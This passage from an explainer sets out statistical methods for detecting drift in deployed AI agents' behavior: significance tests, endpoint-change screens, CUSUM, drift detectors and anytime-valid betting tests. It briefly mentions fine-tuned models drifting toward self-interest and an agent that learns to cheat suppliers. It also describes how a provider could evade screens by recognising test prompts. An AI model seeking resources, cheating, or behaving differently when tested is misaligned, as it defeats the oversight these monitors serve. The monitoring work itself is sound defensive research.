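For example, 29 matches of ten rounds contain 290 rounds, but with r = 0.5 they are worth only about 53 independent observations. The company would need about 160 such matches to get the equivalent of 290 independent observations. Longer matches would add little, because at this correlation a match of any length is worth less than two independent observations.

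Kaplan had the same problem with paraphrases of a single question, whose correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, cites a larger effect from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), where standard errors can more than triple once the analyst accounts for repeated answers to the same question. The remedy in both cases is to resample whole questions, or here whole matches, when calculating the uncertainty.

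Using the same opponents and prompts in both batches reduces the number of matches needed, because the analyst can compare each match with its counterpart. A difficult opponent lowers both results, so its effect mostly cancels out in the comparison. If paired results have a correlation of 0.5, detecting the ten-point fall takes about 150 matches per batch instead of 290.

Two batches of results can't be compared reliably if the grader changes between them. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) combined the prompts of five safety benchmarks with the scoring methods of all five and ran them on 13 open models. Changing the scorer moved the estimated rate of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099. They call that comparison suggestive because the sample is small. In one case, a benchmark's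 own scorer rated 97% of answers to its prompts unsafe, while another benchmark's scorer rated about 12% unsafe. A company that has to change its grader should therefore keep the old transcripts and have the new grader score both batches.

Scores can also differ between servers. Kaplan found differences of up to about three points between server instances running the same unmodified model. The formulas above don't account for this variation, which is another reason for the monthly reruns of a fixed model suggested earlier.

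### Changes that leave the average alone

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the whole distribution of one number, such as how many rounds of each match were cooperative. For every possible value, the analyst calculates the share of matches at or below it in each batch. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose the agent used to cooperate in exactly eight rounds of every ten-round match. It now cooperates in all ten rounds of 80% of matches and in no rounds of the other 20%. The average cooperation rate is still 80%, but all the old matches had eight or fewer cooperative rounds and only 20% of the new ones do, so D is 0.8. With 500 matches per batch, a D above about 0.086 is significant at the 5% level.

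The test is weaker when each match's result is only a yes or a no. D is then the difference between the two rates, so the company would need a gap of about 8.6 points, whereas the test of proportions needs about five. The test also uses only one number per match, so it can't detect a change in the order of moves.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can compare whole transcripts. The analyst chooses a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two transcripts are, and calculates

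MMD² = (average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

The result is zero if transcripts resemble those in the other batch as much as those in their own. A permutation test checks whether a positive result could be due to chance. The analyst shuffles the transcripts between the batches many times and counts how often the shuffled result is at least as large as the original.

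Suppose the kernel is the share of rounds in which two transcripts show the same move. An agent used to defect in the last two of ten rounds and now defects in the first two. Its cooperation rate hasn't changed and D is zero, but the old and new transcripts match in only six of the ten rounds, so MMD² is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8.

What MMD detects depends on the kernel. The kernel above compares only cooperation rates round by round. In two-round matches, an agent that opens with cooperation half the time could switch from repeating its first move to reversing it, and MMD² would stay at zero because the cooperation rate in each round would still be one half. A kernel that compares the wording of messages may instead detect a change of style that no supplier would mind.

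A *classifier two-sample test* doesn't require choosing a kernel by hand. The analyst labels each transcript "old" or "new", trains a classifier on half of them, and checks how well it labels the rest. If nothing has changed, it will be right about 50% of the time. With 500 held-out transcripts, accuracy above about 54% is significant. Reading the transcripts it labels most confidently may show what changed. The classifier can use any pattern it can learn, including irrelevant ones such as a new date format, so the analyst has to remove such clues before training.

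This flexibility reduces statistical power. When cooperation falls from 80% to 70%, with 500 matches per batch, the best rule is to guess "new" after a defection, which is right only 55% of the time. The classifier test would detect the fall about 75% of the time, and the test of proportions about 96%. A company that mainly wants to know whether cooperation fell should use the test of proportions and use the broader tests for a second look at the transcripts.

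### Many dispositions at once

Most companies will want to test more than cooperation. If a company runs independent tests of 20 dispositions at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Holm's method brings the chance of any false alarm back to 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the dispositions flagged, which makes sense if the company will retest each of them anyway. Detecting the ten-point fall at the stricter level of 0.05/20 takes about 550 matches per batch instead of 290.

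Correcting for multiple comparisons can matter even with very large samples. Chandrahas reanalyzed the published scores of nine models on a benchmark with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, each between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not significant after a Holm correction for all 36 possible pairs. Each of the three would have been significant under a plain test of proportions, my usual standard for a single comparison. Only overall scores were public, so Chandrahas could not pair the answers question by question, which might have shown some of the three gaps to be significant even after the correction.

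Combining everything into one overall score avoids the correction, but it can hide a real change. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to see whether their dispositions would drift. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven dispositions did not move, although self-interest (taking options that expand the model's own resources or role) clearly did. The share of self-interest answers rated as aligned fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then retested the dispositions that had shifted most, using new questions, and the fall in that share was about 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher picks out a result because it was large, so a company should also retest a flagged disposition on fresh matches before deciding how bad the change is.

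### Changes that matter

With enough matches, a company can detect changes too small to matter. It therefore needs a *tolerance*, the largest change it will accept without an alarm, and must base it on the consequences of a change, not on the statistics. In the running example, approved configurations break 2% of their agreements and those scoring near 60% break 7%. If the approved ones average 80% and the risk rises steadily as the score falls from there to 60%, a five-point fall means slightly more than one extra broken agreement per hundred. A company that can accept this could set its tolerance at five points.

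Failing to find a difference does not show that the change is within the tolerance, because the sample may have been too small to detect a larger one. An *equivalence test* instead starts from the assumption that the rates differ by at least the tolerance, and the company rejects this assumption only if the data contradict it. The analyst calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change and checks that all of it lies within ±5 points. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

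| Matches per batch | Earlier and later rates | 90% interval for the fall, in points | Significant difference? | Shown to be within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80%, 74% | −8 to 20 | no | no |
| 500 | 80%, 76% | −0.3 to 8.3 | no | no |
| 500 | 80%, 70% | 5.5 to 14.5 | yes | no |
| 2,000 | 80%, 78% | −0.1 to 4.1 | no | yes |
| 10,000 | 80%, 78% | 1.1 to 2.9 | yes | yes |

In the first row, the company has found no significant difference, but the agent's cooperation could have fallen by 20 points. In the last row, the agent has almost certainly changed, but not by enough to matter. If the agent has not changed, the company needs about 1,100 matches per batch for an 80% chance of showing that any change is smaller than five points.

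Kaplan's results show how small a change a real test of dispositions can detect. For a model that gave the aligned answer 95% of the time, a test with 30 questions in six paraphrases each had an 80% chance of detecting a change in self-interest of about three points. For models with lower rates, whose answers varied more, the change had to be 6.5 to 11 points. Most of the noise came from the models, not the grader, so adding questions would help more than improving the grader.

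An equivalence result also holds only for the configuration tested. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, one model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful scored within three points of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower than the comparison model. Kaplan deliberately changed these small models, and none of the questions was a cooperation game, but a company that shortens its agent's reasoning to save money has good reason to rerun its matches.

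### Cheap screens for any change

Running thousands of matches every week is expensive. It is cheaper to first check whether the model's outputs have changed at all, and rerun the matches only if they have.

The log-probability tracking described earlier is one such screen. To measure its sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made small changes to five open models by fine-tuning them, removing some of their weights or adding noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, while a method that applies MMD to the models' written answers scored 0.670. The MMD method would also cost about 1,000 times as much to run every hour.

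Most endpoints don't report log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced B3IT, a method that needs only the first token of the output. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied for most likely first token. At temperature zero, a model chooses its most likely token, so most prompts give the same answer every time, even after a small change to the model. With a border input, tiny numerical fluctuations decide between the tied tokens, so the answer varies. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model chooses the same token every time.

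The user finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. The user then samples each border input 50 times as a reference, and for each later check sends five of them three times each. Several prompts are needed because, if two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will still give the same token three times in a row 25% of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is only about 0.1%. In the field, the researchers also required a change to last at least four days. They found eight such changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, and one matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected a model's name to a different model.

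Fingerprint prompts stay fixed, whereas border inputs have to be found again for each model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which converts short answers into vectors and compares them using energy distance, a close relative of MMD. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five prompts that ask the model to pick from a list of options, such as numbers or colors. A chi-squared test compares the old and new answer frequencies for each prompt, and a formula combines the five p-values so that one very small value can trigger an alert.

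| Screen | Access needed | Cost | Detection results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | log probabilities of one token | $0.14 a year, checking hourly | AUC 0.915 for small changes |
| B3IT | first output token, and border inputs (found on 78% of 131 endpoints) | $2.20 a year, checking hourly; $0.52 on the cheaper endpoints in the field study | AUC 0.9 for small changes |
| Stability Monitor | output text | 800 short requests per check | four of five kinds of change at the next check; a small temperature change after 18 checks |
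| Five multiple-choice prompts | output text, and a trusted reference | $0.003 to $0.048 per check, plus $0.06 to $0.96 once for the reference | over 99.5% correct decisions for four models |

The last row, which looks best, comes from an easier task. Miao and colleagues replaced the whole model, which alters the answers far more than a single step of fine-tuning does. Hourly checks would also cost about $26 to $420 a year.

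### What a screen cannot tell

A screen can react to changes that don't affect cooperation, as the tokenizer change at Chutes suggested. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared seven services offering DeepSeek models with a trusted reference. All six third-party services differed significantly from the reference, but the size of the difference had little detectable association with accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions. Seven services are too few to rule out a moderate association. Still, Wu and colleagues note that a deviation can make a model worse at a task, better at it, or neither.

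Kaplan found something similar for dispositions by measuring the models' internal activity. Training on correct medical advice moved one model's internal measure of power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful content did afterward, yet the model did not behave any worse. An alarm therefore doesn't show whether the cooperation rate has risen, fallen or stayed the same, and the only way to find out is to rerun the matches.

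A screen that detects no change doesn't prove that the old score still holds, either. It misses changes outside the model, such as Grok's altered instructions or a new tool. A provider can also evade it by recognizing the screening prompts and sending them to the original model while other users get a cheaper one.

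## How can a stream of results be watched for change?

The tests in the previous section compare two finished batches. Suppose the company instead runs 20 matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma every day and wants to know quickly if the agent becomes less cooperative. If it repeated the test of proportions every evening at the 5% level, it would eventually get a false alarm even from an agent that never changed. Sequential change detection applies one fixed alarm rule to the whole stream, with a threshold that accounts for the repeated checks.

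### Run length and delay

Statisticians treat an alarm as a *stopping time*:

τ = min{t : Tₜ > b}

Here Tₜ is a number calculated from the first t results, and b is the threshold. The company stops and investigates the first time Tₜ exceeds b, so the decision depends only on results that have already come in.

Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, describe two averages that statisticians commonly use to judge such a rule. The *average run length* is the mean number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the mean number of observations between a real change and the alarm. Raising the threshold lengthens both, so the company must decide how many false alarms it will accept to detect a real change sooner.

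A rule with an average run length of 1,000 matches still has roughly a 39% chance of a false alarm within the first 500, because run lengths vary a lot. *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) credits the statistician Lai with alternative criteria that limit how much the number of false alarms varies. The e-processes in the next section instead limit the chance of ever having a false alarm.

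The oldest rules of this kind are control charts, which Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s to monitor factory production. A basic Shewhart chart plots one number per batch, and a common rule is to investigate any batch more than three standard deviations from the usual level. Suppose the agent normally fails to cooperate in 20% of matches. In batches of 100, the standard deviation is four points, so the upper limit is 32%. An unchanged agent would exceed this limit, causing a false alarm, about once in 64,000 matches. If its failure rate rises to 30%, each batch has a 29% chance of exceeding the limit, so an alarm takes nearly 350 matches on average. The chart is slow because each batch is tested separately. Three consecutive batches at 30% would be strong evidence of a change, but none would raise an alarm.

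### Page's CUSUM

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up evidence from one match to the next. The company has to specify the normal failure rate, here 20%, and a changed rate that it wants to catch, here 30%. Each match then gets a score, z, which is the logarithm of how much likelier its result is at 30% than at 20%:

- A failure to cooperate scores ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.405.
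- A success scores ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.134.

If the company knew that any change must have begun at match k, it could simply add the scores from match k onward. It doesn't know k, so it calculates the total for every possible starting point and takes the largest, or zero if all the totals are negative. This sounds laborious, but every total gains the same amount when a new match arrives, so the largest one can be updated without storing any old results:

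Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ), with C₀ = 0

For example, two failures take the sum from 0 to 0.81, and three successes then bring it down to 0.41. A long run of successes brings the sum to zero and no lower. Without that floor, months of cooperation would build up a large negative sum, and the agent would have to fail many times before anyone noticed.

The average score per match is −0.026 when the failure rate is 20% and 0.028 when it is 30%, so the sum tends to stay near zero before the change and climb afterward. The 0.028 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two situations, which measures the average evidence per match that the change has happened.

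A threshold of 6.9 guarantees an average run length of about 1,000 matches. A run can be divided into attempts, each of which starts with the sum at zero and ends when the sum either falls below zero or crosses the threshold. The exponential of the sum therefore starts each attempt at 1. When nothing has changed, each match multiplies it by 1.5 with probability 0.2 and by 0.875 with probability 0.8, so its expected value stays at 1 (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1). Because the exponential is always positive, its chance of reaching e^6.9, or about 992, in any one attempt is at most 1 in 992. Each attempt takes at least one match, so the average run length is at least 992 matches.

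For the delay, Wang and Xie give the approximation b divided by the divergence, which here is 6.9/0.0282, or about 245 matches.

The guarantee is very loose, however, because attempts last five matches on average and the chance of success is well below the limit. A closer calculation gives an average run length of about 48,000 matches and a delay of about 220. If the company really wants an average run length of 1,000, it can use a much lower threshold and hear of the change in less than half the time:

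| Threshold | Average run length, in matches | Mean delay for a rise from 20% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | about 1,000 | about 90 |
| 5.0 | about 7,000 | about 150 |
| 6.9 | about 48,000 | about 220 |

At 20 matches a day, the lowest threshold produces a false alarm about every 50 days, and the highest produces one about every six and a half years but takes about a week longer to detect a real change. The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it, so a company that wants to avoid false alarms can usually prevent most of them without adding much delay.

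If the agent's normal and changed failure rates are exactly the ones specified, no other rule with the same run length has a shorter worst-case delay than this one. With the threshold at 6.9, this rule takes about 80 matches to detect a rise to 40%, but more than 800 to detect a rise to 25%. The slow response to small changes may suit the company, which earlier set its tolerance at five points. To catch smaller changes, the company would have to specify a lower changed rate and wait longer for the evidence.

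### An uncertain baseline

The company's figure of 20% for the agent's normal failure rate is an estimate from 500 matches in March, with a standard error of 1.8 points. If the true rate is 22%, the average run length at a threshold of 6.9 falls from 48,000 matches to about 6,000. If the true rate is 18%, the average run length grows to about 600,000, but a ten-point rise in failures, to 28%, then takes about 320 matches to detect instead of 220. If the true rate is above 24.8%, the sum tends to climb even though nothing has changed. Because scores also vary between servers, the company should spread its baseline matches over several days and servers.

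A much larger baseline does not entirely solve the problem. In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) simulated a CUSUM that would have an average run length of 100 if its baseline were exactly right. With a baseline estimated from 1,000 past observations, the run length still varied substantially. Adjusting the threshold to make the run length right on average did not help, because a few very long runs pulled up the average and the adjustment made short runs more common.

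Their remedy is to resample the past data. The company would draw 500 results at random, with replacement, from its 500 March matches and calculate a new baseline and threshold from them. Since it knows the exact failure rate in the data it drew from, it can work out the threshold that the new baseline needed. After repeating this many times, it would raise its original threshold by enough to cover the shortfall in, say, 90% of the repetitions. Gandy and Kvaløy found that this added only a modest delay.

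Errors of ten points in the assumed rates are much worse. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, simulated the same rise from 20% to 30% with an average run length of about 500. A correctly specified CUSUM detected the rise after 58 observations on average, while one that assumed a rise from 30% to 40% took 484. The second CUSUM was set to treat 30% as normal, so its alarms after the change came about as rarely as false alarms.

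Ross and colleagues propose a method that needs no baseline. After every observation, the analyst splits the history at each possible point, uses Fisher's exact test to compare the failure rates on either side, and raises an alarm if the strongest result passes a threshold. With 300 observations before the change, the mean detection delay was 78 observations, not much longer than the ideal CUSUM's, but with only 50 it rose to 202. A company that has just deployed a new configuration has few observations to compare against, so it should either run many baseline matches before launch or expect slow alarms in the first weeks.

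### Two detectors from machine learning

A CUSUM on test matches can detect only score drift. To detect concept drift, the company has to monitor how well scores predict outcomes. The *Drift Detection Method*, by Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, does this by following the error rate of a predictor. In the example, the company predicts that every approved configuration will keep its agreements, and each broken agreement is an error. The method works as follows:

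1. After each audited agreement i, calculate the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard error, sᵢ = √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i].
2. Whenever pᵢ + sᵢ reaches a new low, store both numbers as p_min and s_min.
3. If pᵢ + sᵢ rises to p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start saving the audited agreements.
4. If it goes on to reach p_min + 3s_min, declare drift and build a new predictor from the saved agreements only.
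5. If it falls back below the warning level first, treat the warning as a false alarm.

The normal approximation behind these levels needs at least about 30 observations. Suppose 1,000 audits have found 20 broken agreements when the breach rate jumps from 2% to 8%. If the counts follow their expected values, the warning comes after about 75 more audits and the drift level after about 160. The company would then have fewer than 90 saved agreements, about seven of them broken. That is enough to show that something is wrong, but the estimate of the new breach rate would still be uncertain by plus or minus about six percentage points.

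The method detects change more slowly after a long run of quiet audits, because pᵢ averages over the whole history. After 10,000 quiet audits, the same jump would take about 480 audits to reach the drift level. This averaging also makes gradual change harder to detect. Gama and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on artificial data, with and without detection. In one test with a sudden reversal, detection reduced a decision tree's final error from 49% to 8%. In their test of gradual change, it reduced the tree's error from 21% to 11%, but a neural network's error barely changed and a perceptron's rose slightly.

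The two- and three-standard-error levels also don't correspond to any known average run length. Gama and colleagues report that their method raised no alarm on a census dataset that should contain no drift, but one dataset is weak evidence about the rate of false alarms. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, criticize most drift detectors for the same lack of a known false-alarm rate. Five alarms in 500 observations mean little if the detector gives a false alarm every 100 observations. The chart that Ross and Adams propose compares a recent average, in which older errors count progressively less, with the average over the whole history. It adjusts its limit as the estimated baseline changes so that false alarms stay equally likely. However, with the settings they recommend, the recent average depends mostly on the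 last few results. At a true failure rate of 20%, it has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so the chart is better at catching large jumps than a ten-point rise.

*ADWIN*, short for adaptive windowing, avoids choosing in advance how much history to keep. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, let the data determine the length of the window:

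1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part at every possible point, and compare the averages of the two parts.
3. If any two averages differ by more than a limit ε, drop the oldest results and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, keep the whole window and wait for the next result.

For results between 0 and 1, the limit is

ε = √[½(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ)]

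where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of wrongly shortening the window at any one step. The logarithm allows for the many splits that the method tries.

ADWIN needs neither a baseline nor a target rate, and Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on both false and missed detections. However, it is slow to detect small changes. Suppose δ is 5% and the window holds 1,000 matches with a 20% failure rate. If the rate jumps to 40%, the averages differ by more than ε after about 170 matches. If it rises only to 30%, this takes about 1,600 matches, or 80 days at 20 matches a day. When change is gradual, its speed affects how much the window shrinks. During the change, the window usually mixes old and new behavior, so its average lags behind the agent's current failure rate.

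| Method | What it would monitor in the example | Needs audited outcomes? | Sudden change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | failures to cooperate in test matches | no | fast if the baseline is right | small excesses add up while the baseline stays fixed |
| Drift Detection Method | broken agreements that the company predicted would be kept | yes | fast after a short history, slower after a long one | diluted by the long average |
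| ADWIN | match results or audited outcomes | only to monitor outcomes | slow for small changes | shortens the window, with a lag |

The column on outcomes matters most in practice. A company can produce match results on demand, but it may not learn of a broken agreement until months later. It could also run a CUSUM on breaches, and often should, but the detection delay for all of these methods is measured in observations. For a company that audits four agreements a week, a delay of 160 audits would last about 40 weeks.

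### Fixed and moving references

An alarm rule can take its limits from a fixed or a moving reference window. Limits from a *fixed* window, such as the March matches, stay the same until somebody replaces them, while limits from a *moving* window, such as the latest 500 matches, keep changing.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared the two on five simulated agents built on GPT-4o mini. Each agent had a memory of questions and answers and could learn only by asking the other agents. Of 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that kept changing, such as questions about the weather. Agents that could replace old memories stayed much more accurate on the changing questions, while those that couldn't fell to about 20%, no better than chance. The agents that kept learning were therefore working as intended, and a good monitor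 should not have flagged them.

The researchers reduced the answers of all five agents to one number per step and plotted it on a Shewhart chart. When the limits were calculated from steps 100 to 300, the number drifted out of bounds and the chart repeatedly flagged ordinary learning, but it stayed mostly within bounds when the limits came from the latest 200 steps. The number of alarms doesn't carry over to a purchasing agent, because the study simulated agents that look up facts and the chart tracked the group rather than any one agent's cooperation. Ordinary learning would probably still set off alarms, since an agent that remembers its suppliers will behave differently in June from how it behaved in March, often for good reasons.

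Moving limits can detect a lasting shift only for a limited time, as Helm and colleagues state in a lemma. If the monitored number shifts permanently at time t* and the window covers w observations, then from time t* + w onward the chance of an alarm is the same as if no shift had occurred. By then, the window contains only observations from after the shift, so the new level has become the standard of comparison.

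Suppose the company compares each batch of 100 of the purchasing agent's matches with the previous five batches, using three-standard-deviation limits, and the failure rate rises from 20% to 30% and stays there. The first batch after the change has about a 26% chance of raising an alarm and the second about 13%. The chance keeps falling as batches with the new rate enter the comparison set, so the change has only about a 40% chance of ever raising an alarm. If the limits were fixed using the true 20% rate, every batch after the change would have a 29% chance, and an eventual alarm would be nearly certain.

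Accumulating evidence with a CUSUM does not remove the problem. Helm and colleagues point out that a CUSUM with a moving reference stops gaining evidence of a shift once the shift has fully entered the window, though it keeps what it has already accumulated. Change that is slow relative to the window can be absorbed into the reference without triggering an alarm. A CUSUM with a fixed reference keeps accumulating evidence, so it also flags legitimate learning. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both allow legitimate learning and detect every harmful drift.

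A longer window keeps a shift visible for longer but mixes in older behavior, which causes false alarms if the agent has been learning. For methods that search for a change within a window of recent observations, Wang and Xie say the window should hold at least the logarithm of the desired run length, divided by the divergence. For a run length of 1,000 and a rise from 20% to 30%, this is again about 245 matches. With a much shorter window, the company would discard evidence before it had enough to act on.

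The company has good reason to run a fixed and a moving reference together. It approved the agent because configurations with scores like those in March broke only 2% of their agreements. A fixed reference shows whether the agent still behaves like the one the company approved, while a moving one shows only whether it behaves as it did last month. If both charts raise an alarm, something has probably changed recently, and the company can look for an update or a new tool. If only the fixed chart does, the agent may have drifted from its approved behavior too slowly for the moving chart to detect.

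The pair can't be used to tell whether a change is good or bad. An agent that has learned to refuse unreasonable terms and one that has learned to cheat could both set off the fixed chart. After some legitimate learning, the fixed chart may alarm constantly, and people will stop paying attention to it. The company then has to choose a new fixed reference, but it should first check that the new behavior is acceptable. Otherwise the fixed reference becomes a moving one that is updated less often. Two charts also produce more false alarms than one. If each has an average run length of 1,000 and they err independently, the average run length of the pair is about 500.

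Helm and colleagues suggest a different pair, a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM, both with moving references. The pair might miss fewer changes than either chart alone, but Helm and colleagues did not test it. A lasting shift would also eventually become part of both references, and the charts would stop flagging it.

### When interactions depend on each other

The run lengths above assume that each result is independent of earlier ones. This is reasonable for test matches if the company clears the agent's memory after every match. It is much less reasonable in deployment, where the agent may deal with the same supplier for weeks and read its own notes before each deal. One dispute can then lead to several broken agreements in a row.

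Suppose the agent still fails in 20% of interactions overall, but the chance is 47% right after a failure and 13% right after a success. Neighboring results then have a correlation of one third. The failures come in clusters, and a cluster can push the CUSUM over its threshold without any change in the agent. At a threshold of 6.9, the average run length falls from about 48,000 interactions to about 2,500. Someone who relied on the formula for independent results would get false alarms almost 20 times as often as expected.

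The lower limit of 992 no longer holds either, because its proof multiplies probabilities that are correct only for independent results. The machine-learning detectors have the same weakness. Gama and colleagues model errors as independent trials with a common probability, and ADWIN's limit ε also relies on independence. Helm and colleagues assume independence for their lemma and say that this assumption did not hold in their own simulation, though they expect similar results when the dependence fades over time.

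A company can restore much of the guarantee by modeling the dependence. Xie suggests monitoring for a change in the distribution of a score *given the past*, rather than in its overall distribution. For the agent above, a failure that follows another failure would score ln(q/0.47), where q is the chance of such a repeat after the change the company wants to catch. Repeats are already common, so each one is weaker evidence of a change than a failure that follows a success. If the model of the dependence is right, the argument for the lower limit holds again, since each factor still has an expected value of 1 given what came before. Wang and Xie note that the usual approximations for run length and delay also hold, provided the average evidence per observation converges to a constant.

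The model may be wrong, and exact run lengths are hard to calculate even when it is right. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) studies one of the simplest kinds of dependence, in which each value is partly a copy of the previous one, plus noise. Even in this case, the equations for run length and delay have no exact solution, and the paper estimates both by simulation. The company could run a similar simulation from its own records. It would cut a stable period into blocks of, say, one week, shuffle them to make many artificial histories, and choose the threshold that gives the desired run length. Each block has to be long enough to hold a whole dispute with a supplier, or the shuffling will break up the clusters that the blocks are meant to preserve.

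A related approach is to monitor how surprising each observation is. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) fits a small recurrent network to records of successful agent runs and applies a CUSUM to the surprise in each type of record. The method needs no examples of failure, which would help a company whose agent has rarely broken an agreement. But it is designed to detect runs that are going wrong, so it could miss an agent that cheats a supplier in a run that looks ordinary. The paper also reports that the monitor had to be recalibrated for each deployment, so a company can't copy a threshold from another agent or assume that its own will still be right after a major update.

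## How can results be checked at any time without inflating false alarms?

The alarm rules in the previous section limit how often false alarms occur on average, but even an unchanged agent will eventually set one off. A company may want the stronger guarantee that an unchanged agent will probably never set off an alarm, however often anyone checks the results.

Ordinary significance tests produce more false alarms when results are checked repeatedly. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) calculated the chance of at least one false alarm when researchers repeatedly compare two equally good treatments as patients accumulate, each time at the 5% level. The chance is 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows. A company that tested its old and new agents against each other ten times as the matches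 came in would have the same problem.

One solution is to make each test stricter, with a significance level of about 1% instead of 5% for ten looks. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock used as an illustration, the difference between two drug combinations had a p-value below 5% at the fifth and last look, but five looks require a level of 1.58%, so the result was inconclusive. This correction works only if the company decides in advance how many times it will look, which is difficult for an agent that may stay in use indefinitely.

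Uncorrected checking can cause even more false alarms in AI monitoring. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a common way of monitoring an AI grader, rerunning a significance test on a rolling window of results after every new observation. When nothing had changed, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams on one dataset and 67% on another. An e-process, described below, did so in about 3%.

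### Testing by betting

*Testing by betting* measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that the agent has changed. Suppose again that the purchasing agent normally fails to cooperate in 20% of matches and the company wants to detect a rise to 30%. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it on every match. Each failure to cooperate multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each success multiplies it by 0.875. As in the CUSUM, each multiplier is the probability of the result at a 30% failure rate divided by its probability at 20%.

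The company raises the alarm if the wealth ever reaches 20. Six failures in the first ten matches would bring it to about 6.7, which is suggestive but not enough to raise the alarm.

If the failure rate is still 20%, these multipliers average 1, as the previous section showed. The bets are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 no matter how many matches there are or when the gambler stops. Now suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20, and let p be the chance of ever getting there. The expected wealth is then at least 20p, and since it can't be more than 1, p is at most 1/20. This is an example of *Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939:

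P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With the alarm at 20, α is 5%. This limit covers the monitor's whole life, so the company can check after every match, stop early or continue for another month. An *e-process* is any running measure of evidence that is never negative and, if nothing has changed, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever one stops. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, argue that statisticians should give researchers tools that allow repeated looks at the data, because disapproval hasn't stopped researchers from looking. They cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

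If the failure rate is 30% from the first match, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.0282 per match on average. The expected delay is therefore about ln 20 / 0.0282, or 106 matches, though it varies a lot. A one-sided test with a fixed sample would need about 109 matches for an 80% chance of detecting the same rise. The gambler reaches 20 within 109 matches only a little over 60% of the time. But the company can continue betting after that, whereas extending the fixed test would invalidate its 5% level.

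The gambler's choice of bet affects how long an alarm takes. If the failure rate rises only to 25%, the earlier bet takes about 2,500 matches to raise an alarm. A bet designed for 25%, with multipliers of 1.25 and 0.9375, would take about 400. The gambler can hedge by putting half of the starting wealth on each bet and adding the two totals. An alarm then takes at most about 500 matches at 25% and 130 at 30%, and Ville's inequality still holds because a mixture of fair bets is fair.

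Hedging doesn't help if the company is wrong about the normal rate. If the agent has always failed in 22% of matches, the average multiplier is 1.0125, so the gambler gains money on average. The chance of ever getting a false alarm is then roughly 17% instead of 5%.

### An auditing test for changes in behavior

The company can avoid assuming a normal rate if it can run the old model alongside the new one. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a betting test for this situation. It works as follows:

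1. Choose a *scoring function* that gives every response a score between 0 and 1. For the purchasing agent, this could be 1 for a cooperative match and 0 for any other.
2. Give the next prompt to both the *baseline model*, which passed the original evaluation, and the *current model*. Call their scores b and b′.
3. Calculate the betting score S = [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε). Here φ is a small neural network trained only on earlier results, and ε is the tolerance.
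4. Multiply the wealth, which starts at 1, by S.
5. If the wealth has reached 1/α, stop and report a change.
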